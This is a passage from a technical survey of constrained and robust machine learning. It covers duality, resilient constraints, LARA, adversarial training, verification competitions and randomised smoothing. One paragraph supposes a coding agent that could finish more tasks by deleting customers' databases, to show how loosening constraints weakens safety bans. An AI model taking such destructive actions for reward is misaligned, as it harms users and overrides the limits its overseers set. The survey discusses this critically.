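with integrals in place of sums where the weight is spread out. If Σ μ(u)·u is below 1, L grows without limit as v increases, and the ceiling is useless. Otherwise the best v is zero and the ceiling is 10 times the total weight. No u exceeds 2, so the total weight must be at least 1/2, and it can be that small only if all of it sits on u = 2. The lowest ceiling is therefore 5, which equals the robust speed.

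If the designer allows t(u) extra metres on each road u, these weights also give the new speed ceiling, 5 + ½·t(2). One extra metre on every road therefore raises the speed by at most half a unit, which matches the rate found earlier for the worst overshoot. Allowing extra metres only on roads drier than u = 1.9 adds no speed. Allowing an extra metre only at u = 2 adds none either, because roads with u just below 2 still limit the speed.

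*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this inequality for models trained with a constraint on every input. It also describes the weights as a second distribution over the data, concentrated where the constraint is hardest to satisfy. This description is exact in convex problems, where dividing the weights by their total gives a probability distribution, and limiting the average violation under that distribution lowers the reward as much as the full robust constraint does. In the speed example, the distribution puts all its probability on u = 2, so the limit on the average becomes 2v ≤ 10. An expected-cost constraint could be as strict as a robust one if the designer knew the right distribution, but finding it requires solving the robust problem.

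Boero and colleagues define the multiplier of an input as its dual weight divided by its probability. A large multiplier means the input strongly affects the result but rarely appears in the data. In the speed example, the ratio is infinite at u = 2 because a single point has probability zero. A penalty on the average overshoot caps the ratio at the penalty weight w, which is why no such penalty brought the speed down to 5. The dual weight spreads over the roads from u = 1.95 to u = 2 when w = 10, and over only the wettest half percent of roads when w = 100.

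The ratio also affects what a model can learn from samples. Boero and colleagues construct an example in which all the weight again falls on one worst input. The error from using N samples shrinks like 1/N if inputs near the worst one are reasonably common, but like 1/log N if they are extremely rare. When they are that rare, going from a thousand samples to a million only halves the error.

### Why a few inputs are enough

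A convex problem with n decision variables needs positive weight on at most n inputs, even if U is infinite. At the best decision, the gradient of the reward equals the weighted sum of the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality. Each gradient has n components, so if more than n inputs carry weight, their gradients are linearly dependent: some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, sums to zero. Adding a multiple of those coefficients to the weights leaves the weighted sum unchanged, and some multiple brings one weight to zero while keeping the others non-negative. Repeating this step leaves at most n inputs with positive weight.

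Those few constraints alone would give the same best reward as the infinite list. The robot with two force components needs only one direction, at 26.6°, with weight √5. In the second round of the exchange method, the list held 0°, 45° and 90°, with weights 1, 1.414 and 0. The weights add up to 2.414, which equals the reward in that round and proves that no push within the limit can earn more. Because the 90° constraint had weight 0, the designer could have dropped it without changing that round's result.

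Usually nobody knows which inputs matter until the problem is solved. The argument helps little for a neural network, because a billion weights would allow a billion critical inputs, and the problem is not convex anyway.

### The marginal cost of more protection

Bertsimas and Sim used multipliers to price their budget of uncertainty. With budget Γ, their robust constraint is

āᵀθ + Γz + p₁ + … + p_n ≤ b,

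where the solver chooses z and the p_j. Raising Γ by a small amount δ uses up δ·z of the limit b. If q is the constraint's multiplier, each unit of b is worth q units of reward, so the best reward changes at the rate

−z·q per unit of Γ.

The variable z equals the contribution of the largest deviation that the budget does not yet fully cover. For the two motors, the highest safe load at Γ = 1 was 4.17. The motor with the smaller error could then draw up to 0.3 × 4.17 = 1.25 amps more than expected, which is z, and an extra amp of supply would add q = 1/2.4 = 0.417 to the load. Raising Γ above 1 to protect against this second motor's error therefore lowers the load at an initial rate of 1.25 × 0.417 = 0.52 per unit of Γ. Full protection, at Γ = 2, lowers the load by 0.46, slightly less than this rate suggests, because z and q both fall as the load does. A designer can use z and q from a single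 solution to tell whether a little more protection would reduce the load only slightly, without solving the problem again.

### Where duality fails

Suppose a policy must choose one of three responses, and harm may not exceed 5.

| Response | Reward | Harm | Reward − λ·(harm − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 − 5λ |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5λ |

The best response within the limit is B, so the constrained value is 4. But B does not maximise the Lagrangian for any λ. A maximises it when λ is below 1, and C does when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, A and C both score 5, which is higher than B's score. The lowest upper bound that any λ gives on the constrained value is therefore 5, and the duality gap is 5 − 4 = 1.

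Here, an algorithm that adjusts λ during training would alternate between A and C and never choose B. While it chooses A, harm is above the limit, so λ rises until the algorithm switches to C. Harm is then below the limit, so λ falls until it switches back to A. A penalty that applies only to violations does better, because A scores 10 − 5w, which is lower than B's score for every weight w above 1.2.

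The gap closes if the policy can choose at random. Picking A and C with equal probability gives an average reward of 5 and an average harm of 5, which satisfies an expected-cost constraint and earns more than B. But half the time the policy causes a harm of 10, which breaks a limit on the harm of individual responses.

A deterministic policy can achieve the same averages if it faces many inputs and the three responses are available on each one. Choosing A on half of the inputs and C on the other half again gives averages of 5 and 5. If the limit instead applies to each response, the policy must choose B or C on every input, and its best average reward is 4. The dual problem now has a separate multiplier for each input, but each input's problem has the same gap as before, so the dual value is still 5 and a larger network cannot close the gap.

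### Why the gap is small for flexible models

Several theorems show that the gap is zero or nearly zero in problems that are far from convex. Most of these theorems concern constraints on averages and rely on some form of the mixing just described.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes if all rewards are bounded and the Slater condition holds. The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Expected total rewards are linear in this measure. Any weighted average of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy, because policies may choose actions at random. The problem is therefore a linear program in the occupation measure, although it is not convex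 in the policy.

Their theorem covers every possible policy, while a network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network's weights gives action probabilities that differ from it by at most ε in total, in every state. Then the network's dual value falls short of the true best reward by at most

(B₀ + Λ·B)·ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the constrained quantities at each step, Λ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly tightened problem, and γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99, both bounds equal to 1 and Λ = 2, the shortfall is at most 3, compared with a largest possible total of 100.

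Paternain and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent can reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, the gap disappeared. When they replaced that computation with a single step of ordinary policy training, the gap shrank more slowly. Policies that had to treat many neighbouring squares alike left larger gaps, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn the task. They also acknowledge that most networks in use do not meet their condition, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot represent an even choice between two very different actions.

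A second group of results concerns ordinary supervised learning. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, compare the best achievable average loss, P*, with a dual value D̂* computed from a sample. With high probability,

|P* − D̂*| ≤ (1 + Δ)·(M·ν + ζ).

Here M limits how fast the losses change as the model's output changes. The number ν measures the richness of the model class. For any blend of the class's models, some single model in the class must match the blend to within ν on average. The sampling error is ζ, and Δ is the largest total multiplier among the versions of the problem that the proof compares. With M = 1, ν = 0.01, ζ = 0.02 and Δ = 4, the bound is 0.15. Strict requirements raise Δ, which weakens the guarantee.

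The theorem assumes that some model meets every requirement with a margin. If the losses are not convex, its classification version also requires that no single input has positive probability within a class, and that two functions can be combined by using one on some inputs and the other on the rest. These conditions permit the policy that chooses A on half of the inputs and C on the other half. Prompts violate the first condition because text is discrete, but this should matter little if no single prompt is common.

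Splicing doesn't help when the constraint applies to each input. Boero and colleagues instead show that the gap is small when the model class comes close to containing its own blends. Blending outputs on a single input is harmless if the constraint is convex in the output. A cap on the size of an aircraft command is convex, because the average of two permitted commands is also permitted. The minimum refusal probability that Hounie and colleagues set is convex too, because averaging two distributions that refuse often enough gives a third that does. But a limit on the harm of every response that might be sampled can leave a gap however rich the model is, as the three-option example shows.

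### From a dual value to a single model

Even with no duality gap, knowing the best multiplier is not always enough to find a good model. If the policy may mix A and C, strong duality holds and the best multiplier is λ = 1, but pure A, pure C and every mixture of them then maximise the Lagrangian. Training with this multiplier might return A, which breaks the limit, or C, which gets no reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines such shortcomings of weighted rewards and rules out lack of convexity, the obvious explanation, because these problems have no duality gap.

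The theorems have the same limitation. Chamon and colleagues prove that at least one maximiser of the Lagrangian satisfies the constraints (up to sampling error), but training may find a different one. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) gives conditions under which models obtained from the dual are close to optimal. The quality of these models depends on how well conditioned the objective and constraints are, how strict the requirements are, and how rich the model class is. Larger models can therefore make a constrained problem easier to solve through its dual.

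### Loosening the expensive requirements

Multipliers can also tell an algorithm which requirements to relax. In resilient constrained learning, which Hounie and colleagues introduced in 2023, the algorithm may loosen a constraint by an amount t but pays a cost h(t) for doing so:

maximise r(θ) − h(t), subject to G(θ) ≤ t.

Each requirement loosens until the next small step would add as much to the cost h(t) as it improves the objective, which happens when h′(t) equals the multiplier λ. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses the quadratic cost h(t) = k·t²/2, which gives t = λ/k, so each requirement loosens in proportion to its multiplier. The only change to training is an extra term that pulls each multiplier back towards zero.

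In the speed example, with the same allowance on every road, k = 1 gives half a metre of overshoot on the wettest road and a speed of 5.25. Raising k to 10 reduces the overshoot to five centimetres and the speed to 5.025. No finite k removes the overshoot completely, because a quadratic cost barely rises with the first small amount of loosening.

The main practical advantage of relaxing the constraints is that a solution always exists. If a dataset contains the same prompt once labelled safe and once labelled unsafe, no model can both answer and refuse it reliably, and ordinary multipliers for the two constraints would keep growing. Hounie and colleagues show that in their language-model setting the relaxed problem is feasible for every model, so their duality result needs no counterpart of the Slater condition. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) likewise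 relaxes limits on the average error at each forecast step. *Resilient Control* (2020) applies the idea to control systems, with a multiplier for each possible disturbance.

Boero and colleagues instead use a linear penalty of γ per unit of loosening, averaged over the data. They prove that this amounts to capping every multiplier at γ, which takes one extra line of code. Constraints whose multipliers stay below the cap are not loosened, so the loosening falls on a few inputs. In one demonstration, they fitted a smooth curve to noisy points and required it to pass close to every point. Capping the multipliers at 1.3 let the curve violate this requirement at a few of the noisiest points, and it predicted new points better.

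This is sensible when a large multiplier comes from noise or a wrong label. It is much harder to defend for a safety limit, because the multiplier measures how much reward is lost by complying, not how much damage a violation would do. If a coding agent could finish many more tasks by deleting customers' databases, the ban on deletion would have a large multiplier, and a resilient method would loosen that ban more than the others. Capping the ratio of weight to probability has a similar bias. It gives up on rare inputs that require a large loss of reward to handle safely, such as rare dangerous requests. In the speed example, a cap of 10 sacrifices safety on the wettest 5 percent of roads.

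A designer can avoid this by never loosening the requirements that nobody may trade away, and using the resilient method for the rest. The multipliers on the fixed requirements are still useful for diagnosis. A very large one is a reason to check that input for a mislabelled example, two conflicting rules or a safety limit that really does make the objective much worse.

### Finding one multiplier by binary search

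When a problem has only one constraint, its dual has only one unknown. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses this to avoid retraining a language model. Its method, LARA, maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀), subject to E[c] ≤ τ,

where r scores helpfulness, c scores harm, π₀ is the original model, and the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The problem is convex when the policy may be any distribution over answers, so the gap is zero under the Slater condition.

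For a fixed λ, the best distribution multiplies the original probability of each answer y by exp((r − λc)/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting this into the Lagrangian gives

d(λ) = β·E_x[ln E_y exp((r − λc)/β)] + λτ,

where E_y averages over answers from the original model. The slope of d is τ minus the average harm at that λ. Average harm never rises as λ rises, so a binary search finds the best value: if harm is above the limit, λ is too small. The KL term also removes the ties of the three-option example, since each λ has exactly one best distribution.

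The researchers estimated λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They repeated the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, which took about two minutes. As a precaution, they chose a value near the top of the resulting range. In use, the model generates 20 answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc. Tightening the limit had the following effect on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model.

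| Limit on average harm | Multiplier | Average harm achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none exists | not achievable |

At a limit of −3, the constraint does not reduce helpfulness because the model already meets it. Between −4.25 and −4.50, the multiplier rises tenfold, which the Slater bound allows when the remaining margin is small. A developer who sees a multiplier of 17 knows that any further reduction in harm will greatly reduce helpfulness, and that the original model can produce almost no safer answers.

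On 1,024 test prompts, separate scoring models rated LARA's chosen answers as the best compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that don't change the model's weights. The answers were more helpful than those of SafeDPO, which retrains the model, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF did best overall. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same ratings whether λ was zero, at its chosen value or higher. The paper attributes this to the judge treating helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Another possible explanation is that the multiplier changes the scores more than it changes what a reader would notice.

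In principle, LARA's calculation could also limit the average harm on each prompt separately. The objective and the constraints would then split by prompt, so the calculation could use one binary search per prompt. But no multiplier can help on a prompt if all 20 answers are harmful.

### Making the final model settle

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the instability of adjustable multipliers with a problem in which one player raises x·y by changing x and the other lowers it by changing y. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size α, then

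x_new = x + α·y and y_new = y − α·x,

so the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) at every step. With α = 0.1, the pair is about 145 times farther away after 1,000 steps.

Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all steps approaches the solution. But developers deploy the last model, which may behave like A even when the average is good. To deploy the average, they would have to keep many versions of the model and pick one at random for each request, which again lets some responses exceed the limit.

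Li and colleagues use "optimistic" updates, which anticipate the next gradient. In their experiments, they update the multiplier using 2g − g_previous instead of g, the current violation. If harm has fallen from 3 points above the limit to 1 point above, the update uses 2·1 − 3 = −1. The multiplier therefore starts to fall before harm reaches the limit, which damps the swing.

For policies that can be any distribution over answers, the last policy and multiplier provably converge to the solution, with an error that shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The proof relies on the KL term, bounded rewards and the Slater condition. For networks, convergence is proven only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability the policy gives to any answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments,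 that probability is at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ for answers of 100 fragments, so the guarantee may be too loose to be informative for a real language model.

Li and colleagues' smallest test has two possible answers, and the safety constraint allows the more rewarding one at most 30 percent of the time. Ordinary updates kept oscillating, while optimistic updates converged to the solution. Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues. The optimistic version ended with higher scores for both helpfulness and safety. They had chosen step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable, so the experiment shows that optimistic updates work better when step sizes are poorly chosen. It doesn't show how much they would improve on an ordinary method with well-chosen step sizes.

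## Can a neural network be trained and proved to satisfy such a constraint?

Developers can train a neural network on the worst inputs they find, and for some networks they can also prove that no input in the uncertainty set breaks the constraint. The proof needs an upper bound on the worst violation, which a search for bad inputs cannot provide. Researchers use the term "certificate" for a proof that covers a whole set of inputs for one trained network.

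### Adversarial training

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. For each image, the uncertainty set contains every version in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or about 3 percent of the brightness range.

Adversarial training, introduced earlier, relies on an attack, a search for the change δ that raises the network's loss the most on each image. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the update

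δ_new = clip(δ + η·sign(gradient)),

where the gradient shows how the loss changes with each pixel, η is a small step size, and "clip" brings every change back into the range from −ε to ε. Ten or twenty repetitions are typical. The fast gradient sign method is the same attack with a single step.

The attack finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest one. Robey and colleagues add that training the weights is easier than searching for δ. A network has far more weights than it needs to fit its data, which makes good solutions easy to find, whereas the attack can change only the pixels.

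A small example shows how badly the search can fail. Let m be the smallest of ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, and suppose the constraint function is

g = 20·max(0, m − 0.9) − 1.

The constraint is violated when all ten inputs exceed 0.95. Wherever any input is below 0.9, g equals −1 and its gradient is zero, so PGD does not move. A random starting point has all ten inputs above 0.9 with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Almost every attack would therefore fail, although the network is unsafe.

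Weak attacks also give misleading results in practice. Robey and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits using only the one-step attack. The network then classified 98.1 percent of test digits correctly under that attack, but only 13.0 percent under a ten-step attack.

### Robust training as a semi-infinite program

Robey and colleagues set out to replace the search for a single worst change with something easier to compute. Write ℓ(x) for the network's loss on image x with its correct label. Their problem is to

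minimise E[max_δ ℓ(x + δ)], subject to E[ℓ(x)] ≤ ρ.

The explicit constraint applies to the average loss on unaltered images, which measures ordinary performance, and the objective is robustness. The problem at the start had these roles reversed, with usefulness as the objective and safety as the constraint.

The infinite family of constraints enters through the "epigraph" form of the objective. Give each image its own ceiling t(x), and

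minimise E[t(x)], subject to ℓ(x + δ) ≤ t(x) for every x and every permitted δ.

Minimising lowers each ceiling until it equals the largest loss on that image, so the two forms have the same solution. But the ceilings are set during training, and a hard image may end up with a very high one. To get a safety requirement, a developer would have to fix each ceiling t in advance.

Duality then turns the worst change into a distribution over changes. The average loss under any distribution λ is at most the worst loss, and a distribution concentrated near the worst change comes as close to it as desired. The maximum over δ therefore equals the best value over λ, and the average is linear in λ even when the loss is a complicated function of δ. The distributions that Robey and colleagues derive have the form

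λ(δ) = max(0, ℓ(x + δ) − μ)/γ,

where γ makes the total probability 1. Changes with a loss below μ get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their excess over μ.

For example, suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1 and the loss is 1 + δ, so the worst loss is 2. A uniform distribution gives an average loss of 1. The formula gives 1.33 with μ = 0, 1.67 with μ = 1 and 1.93 with μ = 1.8. Robey and colleagues state the equivalence as exact, but here it holds only in the limit as μ approaches 2.

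Because the right μ and γ are unknown, their algorithm, DALE, sets μ to zero. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Starting from the images in a small batch, DALE repeatedly moves each δ in the direction that raises the logarithm of the loss, adds random noise and clips the result. Without the noise, this is PGD.
2. It updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images plus ν times the loss on the originals.
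3. It raises ν if the average loss on the originals exceeds ρ, and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network. "Attacked accuracy" is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a 20-step PGD attack. TRADES and MART are earlier methods that use penalties with fixed weights.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
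|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE with ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

With ρ = 0.8, DALE beats TRADES by 4.3 points on ordinary images and by half a point under attack. Robey and colleagues credit the adjustable multiplier, because none of ten fixed values of ν between 0.1 and 1 reached 50 percent accuracy under attack. But the smallest of those values gave the best accuracy under attack, so an even smaller one might have done better. The last row of the table also beats DALE with ρ = 0.5 in both columns. The clearer advantage of the multiplier is that a developer can directly choose a level of performance on ordinary images.

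### Attacked accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is stronger than plain PGD. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model classified 93.68 percent of images correctly without an attack and 73.71 percent under attack. Its developers had trained a very large network with 300 million additional synthetic images. The model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard scores 94.78 percent without an attack and zero under attack. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench's leading model scores 75.22 percent without an attack and 42.66 percent under attack.

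Small changes still defeat the best CIFAR-10 model on more than a quarter of the test images, and the true share may be higher. Another model scored 71.28 percent under AutoAttack, but attacks transferred from a related network lowered its score to 64.20 percent. Four published defences on the leaderboard have an accuracy under attack of less than 2 percent.

### Bounding a network's output by hand

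A proof has to account for every input at once. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The requirement is that y never exceed 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the network is safe, but a computer needs a way to prove this without trying every input.

Interval bound propagation passes a range through the network instead of a single value. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. In larger networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs before this step. If each input j can differ from its midpoint by up to r_j, the weighted sum can differ from its midpoint by up to Σⱼ |w_j|·r_j, as in the linear policies considered earlier. The calculation takes about as much computation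 as running the network twice.

The bound of 4 is valid but too loose to prove the requirement. The value h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both be 2 for the same input. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence at every layer, and the errors compound in a deep network.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The curve max(0, z) then lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends:

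max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The terms in x₂ cancel, lowering the bound from 4 to 3. If a neuron enters the output with a negative weight, the calculation uses a line below the curve instead. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the curve, so software can adjust α to tighten the final bound without risking a false proof.

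A bound of 3 still isn't enough, so the next step is to divide the problem into cases, a method known as branch and bound:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- If both sums are at least zero, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2. Within each case, the split neurons are exactly linear. A program would use relaxation for the others and split again wherever the bound was still too high.

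Alternatively, cutting the range of x₂ into four strips of width 0.5 lets interval arithmetic alone prove that y ≤ 2.5 on each strip, which is just enough. Dividing inputs this way works well when there are only a few, but cutting each of 100 inputs into four would produce 4¹⁰⁰ boxes.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

When it is fixed which neurons are switched on, the network is linear, and a linear program can search for an input that violates a linear constraint. But 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input violates a linear property of such a network is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly.

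One way to see the hardness is to build a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

max(0, C − A − B)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Add one such neuron for every clause, and for every variable add the smaller of A and 1 − A, which two neurons can compute and which is zero only when A is 0 or 1. The total is zero exactly when every variable has a proper truth value and every clause is true. Proving that the total is positive on the whole box therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was always fast would solve every such puzzle quickly, which would imply P = NP.

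*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tests based on a similar construction, with up to 100 variables. Four programs solved all of them. NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances, and the instances used in practice may be much easier.

### Certified training

Developers can also make a network easier to verify through certified training, which replaces some or all of the loss on an altered image with an upper bound on the worst loss, usually computed by interval bound propagation. The bound is a safe approximation in the sense used earlier. The true worst loss can't exceed it, so lowering the bound limits the worst loss too.

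Training with loose bounds can shrink a network's output more than the requirement demands. Suppose training shrinks the output of the two-neuron network until its interval bound falls from 4 to 2.5, the limit set by the requirement. The true maximum then falls from 2 to 1.25, half of what the requirement allows. With the linear relaxation, shrinking the output until the bound reaches 2.5 would leave a true maximum of 1.67. Training can instead look for weights that make the bounds tighter, but this also restricts what the network can learn.

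Ladner and colleagues report results for recent networks trained with both interval bounds and ordinary attacks. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly, with a proof that no permitted change to the image alters the answer.

| Images and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% |
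| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

At 8/255, this certified accuracy is less than half the 73.71 percent that RobustBench's leading model scores under attack. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. For networks trained to be verifiable, attacked and certified accuracy can be nearly equal. RobustBench lists one such network from 2020 with an attacked accuracy of 32.64 percent and a certified accuracy of 32.24 percent, but its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73 percent.

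Some certificates are missing because the verifier ran out of time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it failed to decide 14.33 percent of the cases for the wider network and 6.58 percent for the narrower one. The wider network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 percent, so it is not yet known which network is more robust.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives each program a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The program must prove that the property holds for every input in the set or find an input that violates it. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics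 processors. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The table shows the winner's results on five groups of problems.

| Requirement | Network parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
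| Advice to an aircraft follows collision-avoidance rules | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A safety certificate for a controller holds in every state | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted power-grid settings nearly obey physical limits | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| A photograph's class survives changes to its pixels (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A small image's class survives changes of 1/255 (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

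How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The winner proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters but left many undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply quantities that depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products poorly. The properties also differ, since some of those for the large network allow only a single pixel to change. The organisers of the transformer test had also removed the images that simpler methods could verify.

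The competition counts a claimed proof as correct unless another program finds a valid violation. On the transformers, a program called ACT claimed all 200 proofs. The organisers had removed images with easily found violations, so a false proof could pass unnoticed. On other problems, ten of ACT's answers were marked as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require programs to supply proofs that others can check.

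A proof about the mathematical network also may not hold for the program that runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that a violation very close to the limit may appear or disappear depending on the software used. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers therefore cannot rule out faults in the deployed program, and tests general software verifiers on 912 examples written in C.

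### Rules for aircraft and controllers

The aircraft problems are the closest to the kind of safety requirement this subject began with. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 small networks takes five readings (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

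One of the properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for it concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. The network must not advise "clear of conflict". The uncertainty set is a box of readings that match this description, and the constraint function is

g = (lowest of the other four scores) − (score for "clear of conflict").

If g is positive, "clear of conflict" has the lowest score and the network gives the forbidden advice. A proof covers every encounter of this kind because the box is not limited to inputs near a particular test case.

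Katz and colleagues' original program took seconds to days on these problems and left some unfinished. In 2026, three programs decided all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The 47 violations are useful too, because each comes with readings that trigger it.

These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time, so they don't show that two aircraft will never collide. Proving safety over time requires a further property, which appears in the controller problems in the table. In those problems, a network marks some states of a system as safe. The verifier must show that every marked state obeys the safety limits and that the controller always leads from one marked state to another. A system that starts in a marked state then stays safe indefinitely, if the model of its motion is accurate. The uncertainty set is the entire range of states, but these systems have only two to six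 dimensions.

Some constraints can be enforced without special training or a proof about the network. Software can cap an aircraft command at 15 degrees, or replace "clear of conflict" whenever the readings fall in the forbidden box. This works if the software can detect a violation before the output takes effect and has an acceptable output to substitute. Software can't check an image classifier's output this way because it doesn't have the correct class to compare against.

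### Randomised smoothing

Another kind of certificate treats the network as a black box, so it can apply to networks too large for the methods above. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to every pixel of an image, asks the network to classify many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading class has probability p, above one half, the answer stays the same for every change with a total length below

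σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this result in 2019.

The reasoning considers the worst possible network. Some set of noisy images leads to the leading class, and that set has probability p. Changing the image by δ shifts the noise distribution. Among all sets with probability p, the one that loses the most probability has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability after the shift is

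Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This remains above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified length is 0.58. The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples. If the network assigns the same class to all 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a certified length of 0.62. If it assigns the same class to 100,000 copies, the certified length rises only to 0.95. More noise increases the certified length but makes the images harder to recognise.

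The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling. It also covers an uncertainty set of a different shape. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 produces a total change of length 1.74, well beyond 0.58. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over the image allows only about 2.7/255 per value.

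Smoothing and the bounds for image classifiers both certify a small region around one image, and neither shows that the predicted class is correct. A developer can still use them on new images. Suppose an adversary has altered an image by a distance of at most ε. If a certificate shows that the answer is constant within ε of the altered image, then the original would have received the same answer. The system could decline to answer when it cannot produce a certificate.

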